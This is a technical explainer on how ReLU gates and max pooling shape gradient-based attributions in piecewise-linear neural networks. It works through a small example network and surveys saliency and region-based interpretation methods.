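# How ReLU gates and max pooling determine gradient attributions in piecewise-linear networks

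## What is a piecewise-linear network, and what does an attribution claim about it?

A piecewise-linear network is a neural network whose input space divides into regions, on each of which the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Networks built from linear layers, ReLU units and max pooling are piecewise linear, and many image classifiers of the 2010s were piecewise linear or close to it. An attribution is a number that expresses the role of one input feature, such as a pixel or a table column, in one particular output. Many attribution methods start from the network's gradient, which has an exact and fairly simple form in a piecewise-linear network.

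### Layers, ReLU and max pooling

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation. For incoming values a1 and a2, weights w1 and w2, and bias b, it is w1·a1 + w2·a2 + b. The weights and biases are set during training and stay fixed when we explain an output.

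Stacking layers of this sort computes nothing that a single layer couldn't. If one layer computes 2x + 1 and the next multiplies by 3 and adds 4, together they compute 6x + 7. Designers therefore put a nonlinear function between the layers, and for many years the usual choice has been ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z). ReLU leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and turns anything else into zero.

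Max pooling is common in convolutional networks, which process images with layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position. A pooling unit outputs the largest value in a window of neighbouring units. If the values are 3, 1, 0 and 2, it outputs 3, and the other three values have no effect as long as they stay below 3.

An input's activation pattern records which ReLUs have a positive pre-activation and which unit wins in each pooling window. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) derives the linearity of ReLU networks by noting that once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU only multiplies by 1 or 0, so the layers combine into a single affine function. The same holds with max pooling, because a pooling unit with a fixed winner copies one value. Inside a region the output is therefore W(x)x + b(x), where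 W(x) holds the effective weights and b(x) is the effective bias.

Mathematicians call such a function affine because it has a constant term, and reserve "linear" for functions without one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) uses the term "piecewise affine" and requires that finitely many flat-sided regions cover the whole input space. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists six definitions of "linear region", some of which depend on the network's units and some only on the function they compute. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows the difference, because it has one activation pattern for positive x and another for negative x but equals x everywhere. Here, a region means a set of inputs with the same activation pattern.

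### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs (x1 and x2), two layers of ReLU units and one output (y). Its only bias is the −1 in g1, and it has no pooling. The table gives its forward pass, the computation from input to output, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.

| Unit | Formula | Pre-activation at (2, 1) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
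| h2 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| h3 | ReLU(x2 − x1) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| g1 | ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1) | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| g2 | ReLU(2·h2 + h3) | 2·1 + 0 = 2 | 2 |
| y | 2·g1 + g2 | no ReLU | 2·1 + 2 = 4 |

So h = (3, 1, 0), g = (1, 2) and y = 4. Even in a network this small, it is hard to tell by eye how much of the 4 is due to x1, because x1 enters both h1 and h2, and h2 lowers y through g1 while raising it through g2.

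### The gradient, and why a linear model is easy to explain

The derivative of the output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input. In a layered network, the chain rule gives each derivative by multiplying the derivatives of the steps along each route from the input to the output, then adding the results. For example, if u = 2x and y = 3u, then y changes 2·3 = 6 times as fast as x. Backpropagation applies this rule from the output backward and reuses the intermediate products. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and a single backward pass computes the derivative for all of them.

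In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, and these weights make the model easy to explain. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes the common practice of multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. The products add up to the score minus the constant term.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts the capital two investments will produce in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted total and the second for $10,000. However, a further dollar would return $10 in the second investment and only $1.05 in the first. The weights and the products of weight and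 value therefore rank the two investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are right.

A deep network has a gradient at almost every input, and researchers hoped this gradient could stand in for the single list of weights that the network lacks.

### Early saliency maps

The phrase "saliency map" is older than deep learning. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, trained a small network on 64 brain scans to predict how often the person being scanned made rapid eye movements. They defined the saliency of an input as the change in the network's training error after removing that input and retraining. Each scan had 34,863 measured points, so computing this directly would have taken 34,863 retrainings. They instead estimated the change from derivatives of the error, without retraining. The largest salient cluster was in the visual cortex,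 as in other analyses of the same data.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained a prediction with the gradient of the predicted class probability. The sign of each entry in this "explanation vector" shows whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the probability. They tried it on a model that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. A chemical group called an epoxide usually pushed the prediction toward "mutagenic", but in steroids its gradient was slightly negative, which agreed with what chemists already knew. They also noted that the gradient is zero where the probability is flat or at its peak, so the vector gives no explanation in the cases where the model is most certain.

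Interest in attribution grew after 2012, when the convolutional network AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) recounts how Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a small grey square across a picture and recorded how far the class score fell at each position. The maps were easy to read and often highlighted a surprisingly small region, such as the dog's face for "Pomeranian", but each one took hundreds of runs of the network.

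Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed saliency maps with one backward pass. They observed that in a linear class score, w·I + b for an image I, the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. For a deep network, they replaced the score with its first-order Taylor expansion around the given image, the linear function that matches the score's value and slope there, and used the gradient as w. The saliency map is the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image is in colour. In a piecewise-linear network, this expansion equals the score exactly throughout the linear region containing the image, whatever the region's size, but may differ from the score outside that region.

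They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, with a network trained without bounding boxes. The correct box was missing from its five guesses for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained on object locations. This is good evidence that the gradient carries information about where the object is, but locating an object cannot show whether each pixel's number correctly measures that pixel's importance.

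The analogy was also ambiguous. Simonyan and colleagues took a feature's importance in a linear model to be its weight, whereas the practice that Unofficial Google Data Science describes is to multiply the weight by the feature's value. In the investment example, the two measures give opposite rankings.

The Google post also includes a case where the gradient fails. An image network gave the correct label for a photograph of a fireboat a probability of 0.999961, but the products of gradient and pixel value added up to only 0.000046. Most of this shrinkage comes from the softmax, a final step that turns class scores into probabilities and is not piecewise linear. Softmax scales the gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the probability, and here that factor is about 0.000039. Simonyan and colleagues avoided the problem by differentiating the class score before the softmax.

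Flat stretches also occur without a softmax. In a smaller example from the same post, the function min(x, 5), which equals 5 − ReLU(5 − x), has the value 5 and a gradient of zero at x = 8.

### Three questions about one output

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping from an input and a function to one number per feature. The definition does not specify what the numbers mean, and people use them to answer at least three different questions.

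An attribution can make a claim about sensitivity, which is how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature. The gradient measures this exactly. It is expressed in units of output per unit of input, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, so it cannot be a share of the output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates this with a regression in which three features had linear effects. The gradient was close to one for all three in every case, whatever the feature's value. This is correct as a sensitivity but useless for finding out what a feature contributed to a given prediction.

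Some attributions aim to divide the network's current output among the input features. Each feature's share has the units of the output, and people usually want the shares to satisfy completeness, which means they add up to the output at the input minus the output at a baseline, a reference input that is often all zeros. Gradient × input and integrated gradients both attempt this division.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but not how that sum is divided among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the product x1·x2 at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature one half. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives everything to x2, the only feature that differs from the baseline. Both results are valid because they compare the input with different baselines.

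The third question, about removal, is what the output would be if the feature were absent. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so one has to choose a convention for absence, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) stresses. Zeiler and Fergus used grey squares, and Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the square changes which parts of the picture stand out. Setting a feature to zero is the simplest convention, but it shows nothing about a feature that is already zero. Mamalakis and colleagues consider sin(x1) + cos(x2) at (0, 0), where the whole output of 1 comes from the cosine, but replacing x2 with zero does not change the output.

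Removing features and dividing the output among them also give different attributions for the product x1·x2. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and setting either feature to zero reduces it to 0, so the two removal effects add up to 2, which is more than the output to be divided.

People often confuse the questions by taking a positive share to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) shows that this does not follow in general, and that methods that satisfy completeness and linearity are often less reliable than the plain gradient for questions about behaviour near the input. For example, a linear term with a weight of −2 and a feature value of −3 contributes +6, but raising the feature lowers the output.

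In a linear model with a zero baseline, weight times value is the answer to both the division and the removal question, and the weight alone is the sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, which include gradient × input, integrated gradients and setting one feature to zero, correctly predict the effect of removing every group of features only if the model behaves linearly. A piecewise-linear network behaves linearly inside each region, but removing a feature is a large change to the input and can easily move it out of the region. In the small network above, moving x1 from 2 to 0 takes the pre-activation of h2 from 1 to −1 and that of h3 from −1 to 1, so h2 switches off and h3 switches on.

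## How do ReLU gates decide which units enter the gradient?

A ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by a gate, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A gate of 0 removes the unit's contribution to both the output and the gradient. Writing out the gates gives formulas for the effective weights W(x) and the effective bias b(x), and shows that W(x) is the gradient.

### From gates to effective weights

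For a pre-activation z, the gate s is 1 (open) if z is positive and 0 (closed) otherwise, so ReLU(z) = s·z. This formula is linear in z when s is fixed, and the dependence of s on z is the only source of nonlinearity in a ReLU network.

A layer's gates, one per unit, form the diagonal of a square matrix D whose other entries are zero. Multiplying a list of values by D keeps the values whose gates are open and replaces the rest with zero. With weights W, one row per unit, and biases b, the layer turns the incoming values a into D(W·a + b).

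For a network with two hidden layers and a linear output layer, this gives

f(x) = W3·(D2·(W2·(D1·(W1·x + b1)) + b2)) + b3.

Multiplying out separates the terms that contain x from those that don't, so f(x) = W(x)x + b(x), with

W(x) = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1

b(x) = W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3.

Each further layer adds one gate matrix and one weight matrix to the product, and one bias term to the sum. Every bias passes through the gates of its own layer and all later ones, so the effective bias changes from region to region, as the effective weights do. A convolutional layer fits the same formula because it is a weight matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. Max pooling adds a matrix to the product that selects the largest value in each pooling window.

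The derivative of W(x)x + b(x) is W(x) wherever no pre-activation is exactly zero, even though W(x) and b(x) depend on x. Pre-activations change continuously with the input, so a small enough change to the input leaves all their signs, and therefore all the gates, unchanged. W(x) and b(x) are then constant near x, so the terms that the product rule would add for changes in them are zero.

Backpropagation computes the same matrix starting from the output, multiplying W3 by D2, W2, D1 and then W1. D2 and D1 appear in the product because the derivative of a ReLU is 1 for a positive pre-activation and 0 for a negative one. A closed gate therefore zeroes both the unit's output in the forward pass and the gradient through it in the backward pass.

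### The regions of the small network

At (2, 1), only h3 is closed, so D1 has the diagonal (1, 1, 0). The rows of W1 are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and D1 turns the last of them into (0, 0). The unit g1 subtracts h2 from h1, which gives (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), and its pre-activation is therefore 2·x2 − 1. The input x1 cancels because it raises h1 and h2 equally. The pre-activation of g2 is twice h2, or 2·x1 − 2·x2. Both are positive, so

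y = 2·(2·x2 − 1) + (2·x1 − 2·x2) = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.

At (2, 1) this equals 4, as in the forward pass. The gradient is (2, 2) and the effective bias is −2. The bias is the value of the region's formula at (0, 0). It differs from the network's output there, which is 0, because the formula does not hold at that point.

The formula holds as long as all five gates keep their state. For h1 this requires x1 + x2 > 0, and for g1 it requires x2 > 0.5. The other three gates all lead to x1 > x2. The condition on h1 follows from the rest, so the region is simply the set of points where x1 is above x2 and x2 is above 0.5. The same calculation for the other activation patterns gives the whole network:

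| Where | Open gates | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > x2 > 0.5 | h1, h2, g1, g2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 | (2, 2) |
| x1 > x2, x2 < 0.5, x1 + x2 > 0 | h1, h2, g2 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 | (2, −2) |
| x1 > x2, x1 + x2 < 0 | h2, g2 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 | (2, −2) |
| x2 > x1, x1 + x2 > 1 | h1, h3, g1, g2 | x1 + 3·x2 − 2 | (1, 3) |
| x2 > x1, 0 < x1 + x2 < 1 | h1, h3, g2 | x2 − x1 | (−1, 1) |
| x2 > x1, x1 + x2 < 0 | h3, g2 | x2 − x1 | (−1, 1) |

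Five gates allow 32 patterns, but only these six cover any area, partly because h2 and h3 can never be open together. Some neighbouring regions share an output formula. For example, the formula stays the same when h1 closes at x1 + x2 = 0, because h1 feeds only g1, which is already closed. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) calls a connected set of inputs with the same derivatives a "complete linear region". The small network has four of these.

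Lee and colleagues also show how to find a region's borders in a network of any depth. Once the gates are fixed, each unit's pre-activation is a linear function of the input. Requiring each pre-activation to keep its sign gives a linear inequality, and together these inequalities describe a convex region with flat sides. The distance from an input to a unit's border is the absolute value of the unit's pre-activation divided by the length of the pre-activation's gradient. At (2, 1), the pre-activation of g1 is 1 and its gradient is (0, 2), so its border is 0.5 away. The other borders are at least 0.7 away, so the network's gradient is (2, 2) everywhere within 0.5 of (2, 1).

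Because the gradient is constant inside each region, all second derivatives are zero there. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used these constant gradients to build networks whose output is constant on each region, and proved them equivalent to decision trees with a linear condition at each branch. The derivatives of an exact ReLU network jump between regions, so to train these networks by gradient descent, they had to start with a smooth version of ReLU and gradually sharpen it.

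Second derivatives, a common way to look for interactions, miss them in a ReLU network. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. At x2 = 0, the derivative with respect to x2 is −2 if x1 is 2 and +1 if x1 is −1, so the effect of x2 depends on x1. Yet every second derivative is zero at both points, because the network is linear within each region and its slope changes only at the borders between regions.

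### What happens when a gate flips

With x1 fixed at 2, lowering x2 from 1 to 0.5 lowers the output from 4 to 3 and brings the pre-activation of g1 to zero. Below x2 = 0.5, g1 is closed and y = 2·x1 − 2·x2, so the output rises as x2 keeps falling. Both formulas give 3 at x2 = 0.5, so the output is continuous there, but its derivative with respect to x2 jumps from +2 to −2.

By the chain rule, opening a gate changes the gradient by the gradient of the unit's pre-activation multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's value. For g1 this is 2·(0, 2) = (0, 4), the difference between the gradients (2, −2) and (2, 2). The output doesn't jump, because the pre-activation is zero at the border and the unit contributes nothing there whether its gate is open or closed.

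*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) studies these jumps in networks without biases. With a single hidden layer, the jump for a given unit is the same wherever the input crosses that unit's border. In a deeper network, the jump can vary along the border because it also depends on gates in other layers. In the small network, opening g1 adds (0, 4) to the gradient where x1 > x2, but 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2) where x2 > x1.

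The gradient also doesn't show how close a closed unit is to opening. The pre-activation of g1 is −0.02 at (2, 0.49) and −8 at (2, −5), but the gradient is (2, −2) at both points. If we used the gradient at (2, 0.49) to predict the effect of raising x2 by 0.5, we would expect the output to fall from 3.02 to 2.02. Instead, it rises to 3.98, because g1 opens once x2 has increased by 0.01. The gradient correctly gives the sensitivity at (2, 0.49), but it doesn't hold for increases beyond that threshold.

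The size of the pre-activation also makes no difference when a gate is open. A unit with a pre-activation of 0.02 enters the gradient with its full weights, just as it would with a pre-activation of 3, even though it adds almost nothing to the output and a slight decrease would close its gate. Gates this close to switching make saliency maps of real images unstable.

### The derivative at exactly zero

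At (2, 0.5), the pre-activation of g1 is exactly zero. The output is 3 with either gate value, but the derivative with respect to x2 doesn't exist, because the slope is −2 on one side and +2 on the other. The standard ReLU functions in the deep-learning libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX take the derivative at zero to be 0, so backpropagation treats g1 as closed and returns −2 for x2.

Researchers use different conventions for the derivative of a ReLU when its pre-activation is exactly zero. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, count the unit as off, so its derivative is 0. Lee and Jaakkola set the derivative to 1 and call the choice arbitrary. Lee and colleagues allow either 0 or 1, as long as the derivatives of all units follow from the same activation pattern.

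The value chosen for ReLU's derivative at zero can make backpropagation return a wrong gradient even where the function is differentiable. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative at zero is 1, but backpropagation returns 0 if the ReLU derivative at zero is set to 0, and 2 if it is set to 1.

A pre-activation is rarely exactly zero when inputs vary continuously, but a unit without a bias has a pre-activation of zero whenever all its incoming values are zero, as can happen over a black part of an image. The usual convention sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to zero, so no gradient passes through such a unit, even though brightening one of its pixels might well activate it.

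### Explaining a network by its regions

One can explain a network that is linear in each region by listing the regions and the linear model in each. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) developed this idea into a method called OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. OpenBox runs each training example through the network and records the activation pattern. For each new pattern, it computes the effective weights, the effective bias and the inequalities that bound the region. The derivation also covers other piecewise-linear activation functions. A leaky ReLU, for instance, multiplies negative values by a small slope, so its "closed" gate has a value such as 0.01 instead of 0.

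The feature weights that OpenBox reports for a class are one row of W(x), and are therefore the gradient of the class score. Simonyan and colleagues had turned the same gradient into saliency maps five years earlier. OpenBox adds the effective bias and an exact statement of where the weights apply.

Chu and colleagues counted the regions that data occupied in three very small networks. One had two inputs and 22 hidden units, and its 20,000 training points fell into 266 regions, out of about 4.2 million conceivable gate patterns. The other two each had 10 hidden units, which allow 1,024 conceivable patterns, and classified small greyscale pictures of clothing. The pictures occupied 78 regions in the network that distinguished ankle boots from bags and 23 in the one that distinguished coats from pullovers.

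On 600 test images from each clothing task, OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities exactly, because it only rewrites the same function. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, often gave inaccurate approximations, especially for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. About half the time, an image and its nearest neighbour lay in the same region, so OpenBox gave them identical weights. Setting the pixels with the highest OpenBox weights to zero also changed the predictions more than doing the same with LIME's highest-weighted pixels.

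One result suggests that these networks made little use of their regions. Chu and colleagues trained a second coat-and-pullover network with constraints that favoured sparse, non-negative weights. A single region contained more than 98% of its training images, and that region's linear classifier classified 89.4% of them correctly. They describe this as a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which the network separates out a few difficult images so that a linear rule can classify the rest. But that rule alone would classify at least 88% of all the training images correctly, while their logistic regression, also a linear model, classified only 84.7% correctly. A better-fitted linear model might therefore have done nearly as well as the network.

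*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, a method that arranges the regions as a tree. Each branching point tests one unit's gate, using the unit's pre-activation written as a linear function of the input that is valid for the gate states set above it. Each leaf stores the effective weights and bias of one region. A complete tree would double in size with every ReLU unit, so RENTT builds only the branches that the available data reach. An input with a new activation pattern has no leaf, and adding one requires the original network.

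This pruning makes the algorithm much faster. Its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier algorithm. Memory is still a problem. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that 10,000 hidden units would require between 31 and 630 gigabytes. Their implementation also handles only fully connected networks.

RENTT reports both the effective weights and the products of weight and feature value. On a network trained to compute the absolute value of x, the effective weights were −1 and 1, the correct slopes. On most datasets, the products differed greatly from the attributions of LIME and SHAP, with relative differences consistently above 150% and as high as about 10,400%. SHAP estimates each feature's share by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other features. Monke and colleagues treat their values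 as the ground truth and conclude that the other methods fail to reproduce it.

The effective weights are the true weights of the region, but this doesn't make weight times value the only correct way to share out a prediction. RENTT's products add up to the output minus the effective bias, while SHAP's shares add up to the output minus a typical output, so the two methods divide different quantities. Monke and colleagues deliberately left this difference in their comparison, and in their two simplest tests it accounted for nearly all of the gap between RENTT and SHAP.

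For larger networks, the main obstacle is the number of regions. A trained network can have a nearly unique activation pattern for every input, as Cheng and colleagues point out, and a list of regions is then no shorter than a list of individual explanations. Their method, REALM, merges regions. It trains a network with a single wide hidden layer to imitate the original, groups inputs whose gates in that layer are similar, and then fits a new linear model to each group. They use a separate linear classifier to explain which group an input belongs to.

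The merged models are easier to read but no longer exact. In predicting hourly bicycle rentals, REALM's typical error was 142, compared with 89 for the original network and 203 for a single linear model. On California house prices, its error was about 18% higher than the original network's, even with 150 groups. The linear classifier was also much worse at recovering the groups than on the other datasets. For images, the linear models use features learned by the imitating network, so their weights don't apply to pixels. REALM's explanations describe a substitute for the original network, a problem OpenBox was designed to avoid.

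*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) keeps the exact regions and uses their borders as explanations. To explain why a network chose an action, its algorithm takes the inequalities that define the input's region, adds the condition that the chosen action has the highest score, and removes every inequality that follows from the others. For the small network's region around (2, 1), the removal step would leave x1 > x2 and x2 > 0.5.

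To explain why the network did not choose another action, the algorithm first checks whether the network could choose that action anywhere in the same region. If it can't, the algorithm flips one gate, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where it can. The explanation consists of the inequalities that differ. In the worst case, the algorithm must check every possible gate pattern.

The number of flipped gates is a questionable measure of distance. In the small network, moving from (2, 1.99) to (2, 2.01) flips h2 and h3, while moving from (2, 1.99) to (2, 0.49) flips only g1. The search would therefore reach the more distant region first, and the explanation could describe a much larger change than necessary. Woods and colleagues report no experiments with users and concede that the explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" because of the number and complexity of the inequalities.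 Each inequality can involve every input feature, so a single inequality could have 784 coefficients for the clothing pictures in the OpenBox experiments.

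## How does max pooling decide which units enter the gradient?

A ReLU gate depends on a single unit, whereas max pooling compares all the units in a window. A unit with an open ReLU gate can therefore be missing from the gradient because another unit in its window had a larger value.

### The selection matrix

For a given input, a max-pooling layer acts as a matrix P with one row per window and one column per incoming unit. Each row has a single 1, in the column of the window's winner, and zeros everywhere else. For a window with the values 3, 1, 0 and 2, the row is (1, 0, 0, 0). If a pooling layer follows the first hidden layer of a network with two hidden layers, the effective weights become

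W(x) = W3·D2·W2·P·D1·W1.

Like the gate matrices, P depends on the input but stays constant under small enough changes to the input, unless two units tie for the largest value. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) therefore treats both max pooling and ReLU as input-dependent factors in the gradient.

In the backward pass, max pooling sends the whole gradient of a pooled value to the unit with the largest value in the window and none to the other units. If the largest value is 3, a unit with the value 2.999 gets no gradient, just like a unit with the value 0. *ONNXExplainer* (2023), which presents a tool for explaining networks with Shapley values, points out that when windows overlap, one unit can have the largest value in several of them, and its gradients then add up.

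Average pooling outputs the mean of the window, so its row is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) for every input, and each unit receives a quarter of the gradient. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) models it as a linear unit with equal, fixed weights. Average pooling therefore adds no borders between linear regions, whereas max pooling adds one wherever a different unit becomes the largest.

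### Max pooling written with ReLU

The larger of two numbers is

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The maximum of two units can be written as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). If a is larger, the ReLU adds the difference and the result is a. Otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and the result is b. If s is the ReLU's gate, 1 when open and 0 when closed, the formula becomes s·a + (1 − s)·b, so the derivative is s with respect to a and 1 − s with respect to b. A closed gate ordinarily stops the gradient, but here it sends the gradient to b. Nesting the formula extends it to larger windows, since max(a, b, c, d) = max(max(a, b), max(c, d)).

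*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) uses the same identity in the other direction, replacing ReLU(a − b) with max(a, b) − b throughout a trained network. This rewrites the network as the difference of two networks with only non-negative weights.

In many convolutional networks, pooling comes directly after a ReLU layer. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so pooling first would give the same output, max(ReLU(z1), ReLU(z2)) = ReLU(max(z1, z2)). If any pre-activation in the window is positive, the unit with the largest one receives the whole gradient.

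If all the pre-activations in the window are negative, ReLU sets every value to zero and the units tie. The software's choice of winner doesn't affect the gradient, which is zero because every unit's gate is closed. Zero is the correct derivative because a small enough change leaves all the pre-activations negative.

### A pooled version of the small network

Suppose the small network's output is p = max(g1, g2) instead of 2·g1 + g2. At (2, 1), g1 is 1 and g2 is 2, so the max selects g2 and p = 2. Near this point g2 = 2·x1 − 2·x2, so the gradient is (2, −2). The unit g1 contributes nothing to the gradient, even though its gate is open and its value is 1.

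If x2 rises while x1 stays at 2, g1 grows and g2 shrinks until both equal 1.5 at x2 = 1.25. Just beyond that point g1 is larger, so p = 2·x2 − 1 and the gradient is (0, 2). Here p no longer depends on x1, and its derivative with respect to x2 has changed sign, although no ReLU gate has flipped. As x2 rises from 1 to 1.5, p falls from 2 to 1.5 and then climbs back to 2, whereas extrapolating from the gradient at (2, 1) would predict a fall to 1.

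We find the distance to this new border as for a ReLU, using the difference g1 − g2 in place of the pre-activation. Near (2, 1) the difference is 4·x2 − 2·x1 − 1, which equals −1 at the point itself and has gradient (−2, 4). The border is therefore 1/√20 ≈ 0.22 away. The nearest ReLU border is 0.5 away, so pooling has more than halved the distance over which the gradient is guaranteed to stay the same.

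The winner's attribution also differs from the effect of removing that unit. Multiplying each unit's value by its derivative attributes the whole output of 2 to g2. But if we set g2 to zero, g1 becomes the winner and p falls only to 1. When the two largest units in a window have nearly the same value, removing either one alone barely changes the output, although the gradient goes entirely to one of them.

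### Ties and numerical reliability

At (2, 1.25), where g1 and g2 tie, p has no derivative, but software still has to return a gradient. Gonon and colleagues break such ties by order, counting a connection into a pooling unit as active only if it comes from the first unit that attains the maximum. With g1 listed first, the gradient is (0, 2). Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, calls this the "native" rule and reports that automatic-differentiation libraries, which carry out backpropagation, use it.

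An alternative, which Boustany calls "minimal", averages over the tied units. It gives (1, 0), which is not the gradient on either side of the border. Writing the pooling step as g2 + ReLU(g1 − g2), with the usual ReLU derivative of 0 at zero, gives (2, −2). All three programs compute the same function but return three different gradients.

Boustany points out that exact ties between positive values are common in flat areas of an image, where neighbouring units compute the same value. In such an area, the native rule sends the gradient to the same corner of every window.

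Boustany demonstrated the problem with a program that multiplies four numbers by t, takes the maximum of the products once with the native rule and once with the averaging rule, and subtracts the second result from the first. The output is always 0, so its derivative with respect to t should also be 0. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 at t = 0, all four products tie at zero. The native rule returns a derivative of 1 and the averaging rule returns 2.5, so the program's computed derivative is −1.5. When all four numbers are 1.4, the two rules agree in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit rounding left a derivative of about 0.00000006.

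Both kinds of error appeared in real architectures. Boustany compared the two rules on LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, using 1,000 random settings of its weights. In 98.78% of cases, the gradients differed only by an amount typical of rounding. In the other 1.22%, the differences were much larger, typically around 0.001.

On VGG11, a larger image network, the difference exceeded Boustany's threshold for every batch of images with 16-bit arithmetic, for 46.67% of batches with 32-bit and for none with 64-bit. Even a tiny difference could exceed the 32-bit threshold, which was only about 0.00000001, summed over all the weights. The 16-bit threshold was about 0.1, so the percentages are not comparable with one another.

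Networks trained with the native rule and the averaging rule showed no noticeable difference in accuracy. Boustany also tried mixtures of the two, with a weight of 1 − β on the native rule and β on the averaging rule. At 32-bit precision, accuracy stayed about the same up to β = 1,000. Training became unstable at β = 10,000, where the first of two tied units receives −4,999 times the gradient and the second receives 5,000 times the gradient.

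All these experiments measured gradients with respect to the network's weights, so they do not show how much an attribution map would change. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) proves that, for networks with biases, automatic differentiation correctly computes the derivative with respect to the weights and biases wherever that derivative exists, but according to Boustany, the proof leaves out max pooling.

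### Grid patterns in gradient maps

With two-by-two windows that don't overlap, at most one unit in four receives a gradient through the pooling layer. A map of the gradient just below that layer therefore has scattered values surrounded by zeros. Average pooling gives all four units in a window the same gradient, which makes the map much smoother.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with a Fourier transform, which separates gradual variation across an image (low frequencies) from rapid variation between neighbouring positions (high frequencies). In ResNet50, a common image classifier, a checkerboard appeared in the gradient after the pooling steps, and the share of high frequencies jumped at each of them. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same jumps, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training.

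The high frequencies weakened when average pooling replaced max pooling. However, the ResNet50 experiment also replaced the strided convolutions, which move their filter by more than one position at a time and so shrink the image. VGG16 is a cleaner test because it shrinks the image only by max pooling, and its checkerboard also disappeared with average pooling. In the trained VGG16, the convolutional layers between the pooling steps partly smoothed the gradient, presumably because each one blends the gradients of neighbouring units.

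Muzellec and colleagues found that max pooling added less high-frequency content when the pooling window moved one position at a time (a stride of 1), although each window still selected only one unit. At that stride, a unit belongs to several overlapping windows and can be the maximum in any of them. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

Strides can produce a grid in the gradient without any pooling. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. If the filter moves two positions at a time, it multiplies each pixel by only one of these weights, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 for three pixels in every block of four and −1 for the fourth. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a more extreme case in ResNet34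 and ResNet50, which have filters that cover a single position and move two at a time, so three quarters of the positions receive no gradient through them. Both grids are the same for every image, whereas the pattern from max pooling depends on which unit in each pooling window has the largest value.

*Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) had already traced grid-like artefacts in heatmaps to strides larger than one, and removed the artefacts by using a stride of one in the backward pass.

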